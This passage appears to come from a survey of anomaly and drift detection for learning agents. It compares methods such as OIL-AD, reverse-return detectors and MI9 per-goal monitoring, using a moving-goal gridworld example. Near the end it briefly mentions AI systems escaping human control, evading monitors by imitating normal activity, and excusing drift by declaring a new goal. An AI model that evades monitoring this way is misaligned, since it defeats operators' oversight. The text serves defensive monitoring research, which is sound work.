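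Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024), in *OIL-AD*, make a different goal part of the definition of an anomaly. They train a model to predict normal actions and treat its internal scores as estimates of how good each action is. From these they calculate two features:

- Action optimality measures how far the chosen actions fall short of the actions the model rates best.
- Sequential association measures whether the estimated value of the agent's state keeps rising. It ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

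On the board with γ = 0.9, the value of the agent's square rises from 0.48 at the start to 1 just before the agent enters the goal corner. If the goal moves and the detector still uses the old values, its scores are as wrong as they can be. An agent that walks to the old corner gets a sequential association of 1, while an agent that walks to the new corner gets −1 because the old values along its path fall from 0.48 to 0.21.

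OIL-AD also did worse on data where normal behaviour had more possible goals:

| Data | Normal destinations | F₁, different policy or detour | F₁, random disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lunar lander | One | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Taxis in Chengdu | Three | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Ships near Australia | Unlimited | 39.6% | 45.5% |

OIL-AD still had the highest F₁ in all of these tests. The number of goals may not explain the whole decline, because the ship data were also noisier and included far fewer training examples. Wang and colleagues used labelled anomalies to tune every method for the best F₁, so all the methods might do worse without those labels.

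### Normal as earning the usual return

A detector can also check whether an agent has collected the expected reward by the time it reaches a given state. Ordinary value functions predict future rewards. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn to predict past ones. Their reverse return is

Ḡₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁)Ḡₜ₋₁

Setting γ to zero at a chosen state restarts the count there. The agent needs to store only the current total, which suits devices with little memory.

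Their example is a small drone that flies between four places arranged in a ring, one of which has a charger. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and an anticlockwise move uses 1%. The drone normally flies anticlockwise 90% of the time, so it has usually used 1% when it reaches the first place anticlockwise from the charger. If a fault makes it fly clockwise 90% of the time, it usually reaches that place after three clockwise moves, having used 6%. Checking the battery at the place on the other side of the charger would reveal much less, because the drone has usually used 3% there when working normally and 2% with the fault.

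The method learns a whole distribution of past totals for each place. If the drone has used an amount g, the reported probability of an anomaly is

1 − P(g − 1 ≤ Ḡ ≤ g + 1)

This probability rose when the drone began flying the wrong way and when a faulty engine began using an extra 2% on half of the moves. In a harder robot-arm task, the probability was above 0.8, which Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson attribute to more variable rewards. They warn that this makes false alarms more likely and acknowledge that simple rules would beat their method on the tasks they tested.

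Because this detector receives rewards, it can flag a changed reward even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. On the board, it would raise an alarm when the agent reached the old corner and received no reward. It would also raise one when an adapted agent earned an unexpected reward at the new corner, so the operators would still have to check whether the agent was succeeding. The drone can measure its own battery use, but where an evaluator supplies the rewards, the detector could check only the attempts that person judged.

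### Training a detector while the policy is learning

A detector trained after the policy has finished learning can use a fixed set of normal data, although collecting those data takes extra attempts. This approach is not available for an agent that never stops learning.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore also tried training their detector alongside the policy. They regularly recalculated the averages from a moving window of recent data. They fitted a second detector to data the first had rejected, and the algorithm chose at random when the two disagreed. The first half of training included no anomalies, to give the detector a clean start. After that, the algorithm deleted any attempt in which it flagged half of the states.

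This helped agents learn despite contaminated images, but the more complex distance measures no longer consistently beat a simpler one that ignores how activations vary together. The results are averages of only three runs per method.

Deleting unusual attempts is risky when rewards are rare, because the first success is unusual too. A detector trained on 900 attempts in which the agent wandered near the centre of the board might reject the first attempt to reach the corner, and the agent would then never learn from it. The detector might also reject the first success after the goal moves.

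Müller and colleagues suggest that a continually learning agent could use an anomaly score to decide whether to keep adapting. This would keep the agent from learning from a broken sensor, but a detector trained on old behaviour could also stop it from learning the new goal.

### False alarms

If anomalies are rare, even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. In Oh and Iyengar's GPS tests, 35% of the cautious version's alarms were correct when 10% of trips were anomalies, but only 18% when 5% were. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 17% to 20% of normal trips. If one trip in 1,000 were an anomaly, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

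Operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes two thresholds for AI agents that use software tools. A score moderately above the limit prompts a human review, while a score more than 50% above it can take the agent out of service. In a simulation, this rule separated every normal agent from every agent with deliberately added drift.

Two thresholds don't solve the problem of the moved goal, because a legitimate change can be as large as a fault. The adapted agent's surprise rises from 0.16 to 31.3, far above any limit useful for detecting smaller faults, so the agent would be taken out of service even though it was behaving correctly.

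The evidence from cybersecurity is also mixed. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, favoured anomaly detection for previously unseen threats. But they reported that human-compiled lists of known attack patterns had historically worked better than automatic anomaly alarms. An advanced AI might also avoid detection by imitating normal activity.

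### When to update the reference

A detector that updates its reference for normal behaviour too soon can end up treating a fault as normal. Suppose the reference moves 1% of the way towards the agent's latest behaviour after each episode. If the share of moves in the wrong direction grows by 0.2 percentage points per episode, the reference stays about 20 points behind. With an alarm threshold of 25 points, the agent could go from 0% to 100% wrong moves in 500 episodes without triggering an alarm.

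Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, tested a drift detector with a rolling reference on simulated software agents. The drift score fell from 0.388 at step 261 to 0.270 by step 299 as the reference absorbed the drift. Fernandez proposes comparing the agent with a fixed record of its behaviour from when it was approved.

In one of his simulations, the share of actions using the safest tools fell from 72% to 26% without any single action breaking a rule, so a checker that looked only for forbidden actions would have missed the change. Comparison with the fixed reference revealed the drift, but it would also keep flagging an agent whose operators had given it a new job.

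A separate reference for each goal can avoid both mistakes. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system that records how often an agent uses each tool and takes each kind of step while pursuing a particular goal. If a trading agent's goal stays the same but the size of its trades keeps changing, the system raises an alarm and can limit the trades until a person reviews them. If the agent declares a new goal, the system adopts a new reference only when the agent's behaviour and outside information support the declaration, so that the agent can't excuse drift just by announcing a new goal.

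On the board, this would give each corner its own reference for normal behaviour. Given a goal in the bottom right, the detector would classify the adapted agent as normal and the agent walking to the top left as abnormal. But if an evaluator's preferences change without anyone saying so, an agent that still declares and pursues the old goal will pass the check.

MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 synthetic scenarios, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two existing monitoring systems. Language models wrote the scenarios, generated the agents' logs and judged the results. The tests covered the whole system, including its permission rules and other checks, so they don't show how well the separate references on their own distinguish adaptation from faults.

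The reference may need to account for more than the goal. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly in the same kind of scenario to measure its normal variation, and taking into account what it has accumulated from earlier steps. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) points out that worn hardware or a badly calibrated sensor can change a robot's behaviour even if the model controlling it stays the same. Updating the reference in such a case would hide a fault that needs repair.

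Operators may also have a legal reason to keep a fixed reference. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a change caused by continued learning may require a new official assessment if that learning wasn't anticipated and tested in the original one. The paper recommends saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and permissions, and comparing the agent's behaviour with that of the assessed version. Operators could also keep a rolling reference to detect sudden changes.

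For a new goal, operators could build the reference only from attempts that an evaluator judged successful. This avoids learning from faults but is slow when feedback is rare. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time and the evaluator judges one attempt in ten, collecting 20 successes takes about 210 episodes. On the board where the goal moves every 300 episodes, the new reference would be ready for only the last 90. The operators could reuse it when the goal returned to that corner.
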